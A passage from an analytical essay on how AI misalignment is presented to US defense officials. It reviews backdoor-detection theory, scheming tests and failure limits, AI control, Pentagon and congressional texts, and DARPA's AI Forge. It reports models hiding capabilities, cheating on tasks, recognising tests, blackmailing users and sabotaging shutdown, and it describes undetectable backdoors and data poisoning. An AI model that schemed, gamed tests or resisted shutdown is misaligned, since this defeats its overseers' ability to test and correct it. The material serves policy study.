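The comparison with backdoors has been worked out most precisely. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when there are cues that it is in training and does not cooperate when those cues are missing. ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, matches the backdoored model to the deceptively aligned one, the original model to one that is aligned everywhere, and the secret trigger to any input that leads the deceptive model to stop cooperating.

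An inspector would most like to examine a finished model and declare it clean, which is the sort of question that TrojAI, a U.S. intelligence research program, set for backdoor detectors. ARC recounts a discouraging result by cryptographers, who showed how to plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the model alone can find. Christiano and colleagues therefore studied detection at the moment of use, when the defender has a particular input to examine. Their game has four steps:

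1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from a class F of possible functions. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, but it must differ on x*.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which pair it is.

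The defender can read a complete description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

The main result is that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee at best a 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε) chance of winning, or one half if that is larger, where Θ means "up to a constant factor." VC(F) is the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins almost always when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

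The defender can win by training fresh copies of the function and comparing their majority vote with the suspect function's output. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoored function differs from the clean one on one input in a million. The defender trains each copy on about 200,000 of the suspect function's outputs. The chance that any of them shows the backdoor is at most 20 percent, so most copies are trained only on outputs that match the clean function's. If the copies' majority vote on the input in question differs from the suspect function's output, the defender rejects the input. With these numbers, the method errs at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

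Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit so well that no defender with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the attacker's cryptographic construction, but trained networks are hard for people to understand, so ARC treats concealment as a potential problem in practice too.

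### Who chooses the trigger, and whether a clean model exists

Defense is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree. Either function could equally be the clean one, so the defender could only guess. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training, so it isn't random. Christiano and colleagues call this the flaw in the analogy.

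The voting method also needs a clean function whose answers the copies can recover. After a supply-chain attack, a clean function may well exist, such as the supplier's version from before the tampering. A model that learned the wrong goal in ordinary training may have no clean version, and a newly trained model may learn the same wrong goal. If the defender trained ten copies of the coin agent on its behavior in ordinary levels, all ten would probably run right when the coin moved. Their vote would match the suspect agent's behavior, so the defender would accept the agent.

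The backdoor comparison is still the best of the three at conveying that misalignment can stay hidden in testing, since an effective backdoor does not show up in ordinary tests. It also does not have to imply an attacker, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes backdoor-like behavior that models learned incidentally from training data. The comparison is weaker on the third feature, because the game covers only whether a function gives a different answer, not how much harm the answer does or whether a more capable system would do more harm.

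A guarantee against randomly chosen triggers does not extend to deceptive alignment, though defenders of this translation can appeal to worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues describe the adversary in their definition as "shorthand for a universal quantifier," meaning that the defense has to work for every choice the attacker could make. ARC accordingly treats the training process as if it were the adversary. A defense that worked against every possible backdoor would also work against those that training produces by accident. But no such defense exists, because an unrestricted attacker always wins. Defense becomes possible in this game when triggers must be chosen at random, and training need not obey that restriction.

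Some defenses may carry over better. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, Christiano and colleagues found a fast defense that needs no retraining and works when inputs are uniformly random. The defender counts the tests the tree ran before answering and rejects the input if the number is unusually large. They call this kind of defense mechanistic because it examines how a function produced its answer. If a defender could spot the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, the absence of an attacker would matter much less. For neural networks this is still mostly a hope. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a method of this general type on backdoors and expresses the hope that such techniques will eventually help identify alignment failures.

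The other promising route is access to the training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. ARC suggests that records of how a model learned could provide a similar advantage against deceptive alignment. A defense contract could require a developer to hand over training data and intermediate versions of the model, which a security office would want for its own reasons.

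## What advocates wrote for defense readers

Between February 2025 and March 2026, advocates at four organizations made the case for alignment to American defense readers. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, and Apollo Research do the kind of work they want the government to pay for or require. CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) are think tanks. All four want more thorough tests or more research, but they explain differently why a model might act against its operators.

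### Scheming as unreliability

In their October 2025 memorandum, Pistillo and Stix build on the guidebook's account of reliability, which describes how a system behaves "when employed correctly." That condition rules out user error, which is probably the first explanation an official would consider. A scheming model does undesirable things even when its operators use it properly, so it is unreliable by the department's definition. It may also be ungovernable, because it can hide its abilities in tests or sabotage its shutdown mechanism.

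This argument applies even without an enemy. Besides badly specified objectives and goal misgeneralization, Pistillo and Stix say accidental misalignment could come from intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown, that future models might adopt during long tasks. Their tests work the same way whether misalignment is accidental or deliberate, because a tester who catches a model lying about its work has found a problem in either case.

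A counterintelligence officer would recognize the advocates' examples, in which a model misrepresents facts to intelligence staff, leaks confidential data to the press, or blackmails its users to avoid shutdown. Disloyal employees do similar things, and the memorandum's main comparison, a background check, also comes from personnel security. The comparison gives officials the kind of specific culprit that Ketelaars's protesters responded to, but the culprit is the model rather than a foreign power.

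The comparison also narrows the concern. Pistillo and Stix list eight behaviors that testers should look for at a minimum, most of them ways to escape, mislead or disable human oversight. The coin agent did none of the eight. It ran past the coin in plain view and lost the reward by doing so, which means it wasn't gaming its score either. A logistics model that had learned the wrong goal and hid nothing could pass tests for all eight behaviors and still send supplies to the wrong depots. An agency could add tests that vary whatever stayed constant in training, but Pistillo and Stix do not ask for them.

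A real background check also looks into a person's past, through records and interviews with former colleagues. Pistillo and Stix mostly stage situations and watch what the model does. CNAS comes closer to a real check by recommending that the government develop cryptographic methods that would let a company prove what data and training process produced a model without revealing trade secrets. That would help with misalignment from any source, provided someone examined the model's history for flawed training as well as for intruders.

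### Failure limits set in advance

Pistillo and Stix would bar a model that does badly in developmental testing from operational testing, which would begin with low-stakes work such as document automation. In these realistic settings, testers would give the model an opportunity and a reason to misbehave while it believed it was doing real work. Pistillo and Stix concede that such tests are hard to build and need constant updating as models get better at detecting them. If a monitor flags a suspicious output, testers can record the situation and rerun it thousands of times in the laboratory to see what the model might have done next.

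Before testing starts, the agency would write down how much scheming it will accept. It would do this in the test and evaluation master plan, which sets out a program's tests and thresholds. An office eager to field a system would then find it harder to explain away a bad result. Pistillo and Stix offer a template with blanks for the hours of testing, the testers' experience and access, and the number of incidents allowed, which could be zero for some uses, such as warfighting.

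They also want the limits on failure rates to depend on the circumstances. An agency might tolerate some failures if evaluators had given the model a misaligned goal and pushed it hard to pursue that goal. The same rate could be unacceptable if the model had developed the goal on its own from its training data. The strictest standard therefore applies to misalignment that arises without an adversary. This distinction appears only in a footnote, but if an agency copied it into a test plan, a contractor would have to meet that standard.

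The limits can only be rough. Suppose an agency allows two incidents of scheming in 3,000 tests. A model that schemes once in every 300 tests on average will almost certainly fail, since testers can expect ten incidents, but one that schemes once in every 1,000 will pass about 42 percent of the time. Pistillo and Stix accept this, and describe the limits as a way to identify clearly intolerable results rather than as a precise threshold.

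Evaluation awareness weakens even that use. If the first model recognizes four tests out of five and behaves well in those, testers can expect only two incidents, and the model will pass about two times in three. That recognition rate is plausible, since CNAS reports that one 2025 model showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time in some misalignment evaluations.

Pistillo and Stix wanted the department to put these limits into its contracts while officials drafted new guidance under the AI Action Plan. In mid-2025 it had hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes under flexible agreements, in which a company that meets agreed "success metrics" can go on to a production contract. Under their proposal, a company whose model schemed more often than the metrics allowed would not get that contract. Pistillo and Stix think this is urgent because the companies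 will probably never release these custom models publicly, so outside researchers could not catch what government testers missed. In December, Apollo Research (2025) connected the same proposals to a steering committee on advanced AI that Congress's defense authorization legislation required.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors sometimes catch them reasoning openly about how to deceive a user. Training a model to stop writing such things may only teach it to hide them. CNAS warns that government buyers who punish visible reasoning may push developers toward concealment. A company whose production contract depends on a count of incidents has the same incentive, because it can lower the count by training the model to do well on the tests without fixing it. Pistillo and Stix do not address this problem. An agency could reduce it by keeping some tests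 secret from the developer and by treating candid reasoning as useful evidence.

### Alignment as a competitive advantage

In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, AE Studio's chief executive, Rosenblatt (2025), reported in February that officials in Washington had started to take advanced AI seriously but were wary of anything called "safety," which they associated with regulation and delay. He responded to this wariness by denying that alignment requires a trade-off. He was writing as a conservative who wanted other advocates to treat conservatives as partners.

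Rosenblatt compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. A group of designers insisted on a light, agile aircraft, and military leaders at first dismissed the idea as naive. Air forces around the world later bought the plane because it outperformed heavier ones, whether or not they shared the designers' theories. Rosenblatt expects alignment to spread the same way, and he thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback already has. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and training moves the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it made better products.

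Rosenblatt supports the argument with ten research papers. In one, researchers trained a model for about an hour on some 50,000 examples of criticizing wrong solutions, and it did as well at math as models trained on far more data. In another, evaluators preferred a fairly small model's feedback on other models' answers to feedback from much larger models. A third paper is about mitigating the "alignment tax," the loss of ability that alignment training can cause, so its premise is that the loss he wants to play down is real. He does say that not every technique's benefits will make up for its drawbacks.

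The papers support the modest claim that some techniques from alignment research also make models more accurate or helpful. None of Rosenblatt's ten summaries describes a test of whether a model would pursue the wrong goal once conditions changed. His main example also fits the argument poorly, because the robotic arm learned to block the camera from human feedback, and its raters approved. Buyers of the F-16 could see how well it turned, but a buyer who sees only that a model's answers please people can't tell whether it has learned to do the task or just to appear to do it.

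This essay describes no attacker, but it also doesn't explain how a model comes to have the wrong goal, so an official would not learn from it that misalignment can stay hidden during tests. Rosenblatt also nearly reverses the third feature, suggesting in a note that, for sufficiently advanced AI, reliably aligned behavior "may be just another capability." If so, better models would tend to be better aligned, and an official could reasonably rely on competition to improve alignment.

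Rosenblatt does not want officials to draw that conclusion. He asks for grants, computing credits or preference in contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods, with no penalty for those that don't. He would also use AI systems for alignment research, and he thinks the expense is justified even if only about 1 percent of their output is useful. Finally, he would reserve some computing power in data centers on federal land for alignment research that does not hold back capabilities.

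*Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, a December essay for The Wall Street Journal (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025), argued that the market would not fund all this work itself because companies optimize for commercial performance and neglect security problems that have no commercial importance. This is hard to reconcile with the February essay unless some alignment research improves products and some doesn't. Work on goals that a model hides from its testers probably belongs to the second group, and evidence about the first group does little to support it.

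The December essay also links alignment to foreign adversaries. Rosenblatt and Berg define alignment as keeping a system's objectives faithful to its mission across new situations, long periods and adversarial pressure. Only the last of these involves an opponent. But their explanation of the danger goes straight from research on "sleeper agents," or backdoored models, to Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications and infrastructure. They then cite a former Google engineer who faced charges of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for Beijing. He had pleaded not guilty, and nobody had accused him of tampering with a model. They warn that neglecting alignment can let adversaries compromise American AI. A reader could finish the essay without learning that a model may go wrong even when no adversary has tampered with it.

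These advocates also present China as the rival. They say Beijing is moving systematically on alignment, citing an $8.2 billion AI investment fund and official language about "safe, reliable and controllable" systems. A fund for the AI industry isn't evidence of spending on alignment, and the American principles of reliability and governability contain similar language.

The advocates' requests are better than their examples. They want defense contracts to reserve computing resources for interpretability, verified shutdown procedures, the removal of sleeper agents and the long-term stability of a model's objectives. This work, especially on stable objectives, would address the core of the misalignment problem, which doesn't depend on an adversary. That would be true even if the official who signed the contract was thinking only about China.

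### Integrity and secret loyalties

In *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) borrow the term "integrity" from information security, which aims to keep information secret, uncorrupted and available. They argue that protection against corruption has received too little attention in AI. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, so only an attack can compromise it. By this definition the coin agent has perfect integrity, since nobody modified it.

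Banerjee and Aarne open with a scenario set in 2028. Chinese operatives poison the training data of a popular coding model, which then introduces subtle flaws into software written for American users. The developer takes nine months to find out, and by then no one can tell which code is safe. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack subversion, because the model serves the attacker, and they distinguish it from sabotage, which only makes the model worse. The form of subversion they fear most in the long term is a secret loyalty, in which a model persistently works for an attacker's interests without needing a trigger.

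Two of the three features remain in this account: a backdoor can lie dormant through testing, and greater capability makes the problem worse. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias could make a future model scheme. They describe something very close to a misaligned model that hides its goals, except that someone else chose the goals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, makes this difference explicit by defining a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an AI company executive. The definition excludes a model that learned a goal from ordinary training, because that model isn't loyal to anyone.

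Banerjee and Aarne also worry about enemies who are not foreign, such as executives at AI companies, who can override security controls and might want a powerful model to serve them personally. They list misaligned AI agents, meaning systems that acquired unintended goals in training, as one of four "threat actors," alongside states, insiders and terrorists. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor to pass those goals on. The first model can go wrong without an attacker, but it then becomes its successor's attacker. Their security framework therefore covers misalignment when the misaligned model attacks something. A model that went wrong on its own and then simply did its assigned job badly would still not count as an integrity problem.

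The web summary of IAPS's *AI Integrity* lists states, insiders and terrorists as attackers but omits the misaligned agents included in the full report. Pistillo and Stix's one-page version of their memorandum keeps the failure limits and does not mention enemies, but it leaves out the distinction between accidental and deliberate misalignment, so a reader learns what a scheming model might do but not why it would scheme. Busy officials are likely to see these short versions first. Someone used to thinking about sabotage could easily assume a saboteur was responsible, but the texts record only advocates' claims, so they can't show whether any official drew that conclusion.

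### A separate problem from reliability

The March 2026 CNAS paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu calls misalignment a "separate but related problem" to general reliability, for three reasons. Misalignment can stay invisible in testing. It can also get worse as a system becomes more capable, as when a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets gets better at finding them. Finally, its errors tend to compound, because they all serve the same wrong objective.

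The CNAS paper passes this check, as expected, because the check was adapted from it. Its recommendations are a better test, and most of them also keep the non-adversarial core. CNAS recommends that agencies hire people who know alignment research specifically, and that they test AI in realistic replicas of military systems, like the ranges the armed forces already use for cyber operations. It also wants research agencies to fund work that companies neglect. Finally, it suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and no single fault affects every system. The correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues found would weaken that safeguard.

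If scheming is a form of unreliability, as Apollo's memorandum presents it, existing test teams can add it to the list of things they test for. Treating misalignment as a separate problem, as CNAS does, requires the department to accept and staff a new category, which is a harder request. The two groups don't treat this difference as a dispute. CNAS supports its statement that misalignment adds to ordinary unreliability by citing Pistillo's January 2026 article in Lawfare, a national security law outlet, titled "Keep AI Testing Defense-Worthy."

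The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, classifies model behavior by intent. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* puts ordinary errors, such as accidental false statements, at one end of a spectrum and treats them as reliability failures. It treats strategic behavior as more concerning. The coin agent fits neither category well, since it pursued a goal competently but didn't try to outwit anyone. CNAS's distinction handles this case better because it depends on what the system is pursuing, not on whether it is devious.

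CNAS also explains how enemies can expose the fault without causing it. War produces unfamiliar conditions, partly because opponents disrupt each other's systems, and a wrong goal is likely to show up in those conditions. An enemy may move the coin, but the agent had learned to run right before the enemy was involved. This is probably the most useful point in the debate for a defense audience, because it lets an officer keep thinking about the enemy and still ask what the model learned in training.

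Military work may also create its own alignment problems. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence service needs them to withhold information from people without clearance and sometimes to deceive. CNAS wants models to withhold information or deceive only when authorized, as officers do, and acknowledges that this is harder to train.

Much of the evidence in CNAS's March paper came from contrived experiments, as the paper acknowledges. By July, CNAS (2026) could cite more ordinary misconduct, in which models cheated without an attacker telling them to. The evaluation group METR had found cheating in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to.

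CNAS states that the March paper had support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder that has long paid for AI safety research. CNAS also states that it keeps full editorial control. Because of this funding, the paper is not evidence that defense institutions reached this view by themselves, though the funding doesn't make the argument wrong. The texts are also not independent of one another. Pistillo and Stix thank Withers for comments, Withers and his coauthors thank Pistillo, and Kim had earlier worked on AI security at IAPS. CNAS also thanks Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

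### The remedies compared

| Text | Who or what causes the failure | Is an enemy needed? | Remedy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, February 2025 | Not explained; the complaint is neglected research | No | Incentives for companies, automated alignment research, reserved computing power |
| Pistillo and Stix, October 2025 | Training, or someone who designs or poisons the model | No | Tests for scheming, tests of controls, failure limits set in advance |
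| Rosenblatt and Berg, December 2025 | Mainly foreign adversaries | Not by their definition, but their examples suggest it | Public research funding, alignment work in defense contracts, federal research zones |
| Banerjee and Aarne, January 2026 | States, insiders, terrorists or misaligned AI agents that tamper with a model | Yes, though it can be another AI | Government attack exercises, security standards, shared threat intelligence, new research programs |
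| CNAS, March 2026 | Training; enemies may expose the fault | No | Alignment specialists, realistic test ranges, tests of controls, verified training history, several suppliers |

The advocates agree more on remedies than on diagnoses. Pistillo and Stix, Banerjee and Aarne, and CNAS all ask for work on AI control, meaning safeguards that monitor and restrict a model on the assumption that it may be working against its operators. Pistillo and Stix compare these safeguards to a second parachute, for when tests miss something. Banerjee and Aarne accept that nobody may ever be certain a model is clean, so they want to detect and block bad behavior while the model is in use. A monitor that stops a model from sending out classified files works equally well whether the model is acting on a planted loyalty or on a goal that emerged in training. Most of the other integrity measures apply less broadly.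 Access controls and tamper-proof logs, for example, would not have helped with the coin agent.

Control is therefore the easiest remedy for the two sides to share, and an official who believes only in the threat of sabotage could still fund it. It contains a misaligned model but does not correct it. Pistillo and Stix distinguish it from making a model willing to accept correction, which remains unsolved. They also set two conditions for trusting a test of controls. The people playing the model must be at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model would be, and the safeguards must be likely to work as well in real use as they did in the test. The first condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, so a department that took it seriously would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier delivered a more capable version, even if its intelligence officers had found no new threat.

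## What government strategies, laws and research programs say

Pentagon officials were writing about AI systems that misbehave without enemy interference before most of these advocates approached them. The department adopted its AI principles in 2020 and published its testing guidebook in February 2025, eight months before Pistillo and Stix's memorandum. The concern may therefore appear in an official text without advocates having put it there. The texts also differ in force. A guidebook only advises testers, a secretary's memorandum can overrule that advice, and a statute binds the secretary.

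### Wrong goals in the testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's 2020 definitions of "reliable" and "governable" apply whether or not there is an enemy. But the department promised to test reliability only within each system's "explicit, well-defined uses," which are easier to write down for a missile's target seeker than for a chatbot. The department acknowledges in its guidebook that people often use generative models for purposes quite different from those the developers trained them for. ChatGPT's developers, for example, were somewhat surprised that it could write computer programs. Testers may therefore have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how reliable it is at the task in the contract.

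The department also uses "misalignment" in the guidebook to mean a gap between mission success and the reward function, the rule that scores a model in training. It compares this to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. The glossary defines reward hacking as exploiting an imperfection in how the "state space and reward function" capture the real world. The state space is the set of situations the model can encounter. By this definition, the coin agent arguably hacked its reward, because its training levels captured only one of the places a coin could be. AI researchers would not usually call this reward hacking, since the agent's scoring rule was correct. Testers therefore have an official term, reward hacking, that can cover both a badly written objective and a goal that fits only the training conditions.

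Metamorphic testing, one of the methods in the guidebook, would have exposed the agent if a tester had thought to move the coin. In this method, the tester may not know the correct output for a given input but knows how the output should change when the input changes. The agent's route should change if the coin moves and stay the same if only the background color changes. The agent would probably pass the color test, but it would fail the test in which the coin moves.

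The guidebook deals well with the danger that testing won't reveal misalignment. The department warns that a model can pass a few tests by luck, and that decision makers need assurance that it is deciding "for the right reasons." The department suggests leaving diagnostic instruments in fielded systems, much as airliners carry flight recorders, even though they add weight and need power and cooling. The guidebook covers harm that grows with capability less thoroughly. Its closest warning is that improving a system's average or peak performance can worsen its rare failures, which is different from a system becoming better at the wrong task.

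All this is advice, and the department left fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions. A firmer rule covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not cover a language model that drafts supply plans. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, a review panel must verify that the planned tests are sufficient for the possible consequences of "unintended engagements or interference by unauthorized parties." A program manager therefore has to plan for failures that occur without an enemy as well as failures that an enemy causes.

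### "Alignment" in the Pentagon's lexicon

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, uses "alignment" in a different sense. Its lexicon of AI terms defines alignment as a measure of whether generative models represent "human preferences or values" in their behavior and outputs. It defines an "alignment problem" as a mismatch between a model's responses and people's "moral or aesthetic preferences." The CDAO cites a keyword list from a collection of language-model tests for the first definition, and a popular book on machine learning and human values for the second.

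These definitions don't require an attacker, but they leave out most other features of misalignment. The coin agent would not have an alignment problem even if the definitions covered game-playing agents, because nobody has a moral or aesthetic objection to running right. Sending ammunition to the wrong depot isn't an aesthetic failure either. The definitions also don't indicate that the problem could go unnoticed during tests or grow with capability.

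The CDAO lists both entries under "AI Ethics and Governance" and data poisoning under "Security." An official could reasonably infer that a poisoned model is a threat to the mission, while a misaligned one is a matter for ethicists. This gives advocates a good reason to say "reliability" instead of "alignment," since the guidebook's account of reliability is closer to what they mean than the department's definition of alignment.

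*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed bringing the Pentagon's terms closer to those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Reliable" would become "reliability," and "governable" would become "safe." A shared vocabulary would help companies that sell to several agencies. But governability includes an operator's power to switch a system off, which a reader would not guess from the word "safe."

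### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues for interpretability research on grounds that don't depend on an adversary. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behavior is hard to predict and the model is hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan, as quoted in DARPA's *AI Forge*, called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

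Unpredictability and misalignment overlap but are different problems. After researchers had moved the coin a few times, they could predict the agent's behavior quite well, but it was still pursuing the wrong goal. A program that aimed only at predictability could count that as success. In practice, researchers who want to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions have to find out what it has learned, so the plan's rationale supports much of the work needed to address misalignment.

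The Pentagon's next strategy gave testers less time. In a January 9 memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth did not define the phrase, and he may not have meant it as AI researchers do. In large organizations, alignment often means agreement among offices, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. He made the same point that month in a speech at SpaceX. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, he also complained there about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years." He may have been telling people to stop waiting for every committee to agree. The sentence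 is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon considered the risk of misaligned AI and decided to accept it.

Hegseth's orders affect testing, whatever he meant. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers," alongside contracting and hiring. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told the CDAO to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

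A short deadline limits what testers can learn. Suppose a team can stage 100 realistic trials a month. By the rule of three, a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably no higher than 3 percent. After a year of clean trials on the same model, that limit would fall to 0.25 percent. If a new model arrives every month, the limit stays at 3 percent, because results from the old model may not hold for the new one. According to the guidebook, developers generally cannot predict how much retraining will change a model's performance.

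The strategy has a reasonable defense. Hegseth wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and push out updates quickly. Real use includes conditions that no test range does, and a model cannot pass by behaving well only in tests if the evidence comes from ordinary work. A bad model can also be replaced quickly.

This defense works only if someone checks for the right problem. The Department of War plans to judge projects on speed, usage and mission impact, and to base future funding mainly on usage and impact. People will use a model heavily if it performs well in the conditions they have seen so far, as the coin agent did. Low usage might reveal an unreliable model, but is unlikely to reveal one that is good at hiding what it does. The scale also matters, since one of the strategy's seven lead projects offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff,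 and another develops AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks.

In the same memorandum, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI." He barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and required contracts to permit "any lawful use," a demand that figured in the department's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. An advocate could still argue that a model that lies to its operator about its own work fails the memorandum's standard of "objectively truthful responses." But Hegseth introduced that standard to exclude ideology, and a test for political slant would not detect a model that hides a failed task.

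### What Congress required

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so requirements that Congress wrote into law are harder for the department to drop. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains several relevant sections. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a preliminary reading written between the House and Senate votes, identifies those its staff considered most important.

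Three of these sections concern threats from enemies. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on protecting AI from threats such as tampering, data leaks and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Section 1513 calls for a framework of security standards to protect against insiders, poisoned data and tampering. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on theft or sabotage by hostile states.

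The other provisions apply whether or not an adversary is involved. Under section 1533, the CDAO leads a team that must develop a standard way to assess the models the department uses now and guidelines for models it may use later. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, including measures of trustworthiness. Section 224 allows the department to set up research institutes that could build places to test AI before deployment.

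Section 1535 comes closest to the original concern about misalignment. It creates a steering committee for AI that is more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence." The committee must consider how commanders would maintain oversight of such systems and how people could override them. The section thus keeps governability and also the link between capability and danger, a link the department's testing guidance barely mentions.

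Congress was much more specific about attacks than about training. The passages that Apollo Research summarizes list tampering, poisoning, injection and theft, but they don't list the ways a model can learn the wrong goal. An agency could comply fully with section 1513 and still approve the coin agent. Under section 1533, whether the agent passed would depend on what the CDAO's team put into its assessment. The team could require testers to vary whatever stayed constant in training, or it could accept average scores on a standard set of questions.

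This difference also affects how advocates explain the law. In their October memorandum, Pistillo and Stix had treated accidental and deliberate misalignment together. In December, Apollo Research explained the two security provisions as protection against malicious actors who might induce misalignment by designing a misaligned model or poisoning its data. That is a fair reading of those provisions, but it also shows how a law about enemies can lead advocates to emphasize deliberate attacks, even when their own research is mostly about models that nobody has attacked.

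### AI Forge's fifteen challenges

AI Forge, the program the AI Action Plan called for, is the clearest official treatment of the non-adversarial core. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for evaluating AI models. DARPA's June 2026 guide to the program sets fifteen challenges for university researchers, five in each of three "thrusts."

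DARPA gives the same reason for the program as advocates do, that companies neglect such work. It also drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

The table classifies the challenges by the cause of failure DARPA describes. "Either" means that DARPA doesn't single out an enemy or a wrongly learned goal as the cause, so the research could help with both.

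| Thrust | Challenge | Source of the trouble | Enemy, wrong goal or either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal explanations that predict behavior | Unknown mechanisms inside the model | Either |
| Interpretability | Tracing failures that build up over many steps | An earlier interaction, an outside input or gradual drift | Either |
| Interpretability | Automated explanations | Fluent explanations that misstate what the model did | Either |
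| Interpretability | Explaining the actions of AI agents | Flawed reasoning, brittle plans or a particular training process | Either |
| Interpretability | Evaluating AI-generated science | Errors that human experts may miss | Either |
| Control | Models that can be steered | Misspecified or misgeneralized goals | Wrong goal |
| Control | Records of where a system's parts came from | Flawed data, code or updates, some produced by other AI | Either |
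| Control | Sandboxes that restrict agents | Learned goals that diverge from operators' intent | Wrong goal |
| Control | Intervention during operation | Any departure from operators' intent | Either |
| Control | Tests that predict behavior in use | Agents that recognize tests, deception, drifting goals | Either |
| Robustness | Resilience to compromised training data | Poisoning and backdoors | Enemy |
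| Robustness | Defending systems that interact with attackers | Opponents that probe and adapt | Enemy |
| Robustness | Protecting groups of agents | Agents or messages that an enemy has subverted | Enemy |
| Robustness | Securing systems that keep learning | Manipulated streams of data | Enemy |
| Robustness | Measuring robustness | Adaptive attacks | Enemy |

Ten of the fifteen challenges do not depend on an enemy. The two about failures caused by wrong goals are both in the control thrust, where DARPA uses researchers' own terms, "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization." It says many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs. A contractor working on these challenges could use the coin agent as a test case without changing the terminology.

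The control thrust also keeps the other two features. DARPA argues that control becomes critical as systems grow more capable and autonomous, and that present methods do not scale. It also warns that capable agents can learn to recognize a test environment and game the evaluation. Some of the proposed work would change the model so that it recognizes its own uncertainty and asks a person for guidance. The rest would monitor, restrict or correct a model while it operates. DARPA therefore uses "control" more broadly than Pistillo and Stix's memorandum, where AI control covers only containment.

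In the challenge on sandboxes, DARPA applies the computer security principle of "zero trust" to the AI agent. Under zero trust, a network treats no user or device as safe just because it is already inside. DARPA's main reason for applying the principle is that "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent." This is frame bridging, since a security office can use a principle it already accepts without believing that a foreign power is behind the threat.

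DARPA's previous robustness program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was narrower than AI Forge. It funded defenses against deceptive inputs and poisoned data, along with tools for testing those defenses. That subject is one of AI Forge's three thrusts.

The robustness thrust still shows what researchers can miss when they focus on an adversary. For systems that keep learning in the field, DARPA wants methods that distinguish "benign distribution shift" from data an adversary has injected. Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ from those in training. The moved coin is a benign shift, since nobody moved it to cause harm, yet it made the agent fail. A filter that blocked only hostile data would let in the conditions that expose a wrong goal. The control thrust could make up for this, but only if the same system went through both kinds of test.

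### The charge of "safety revisionism"

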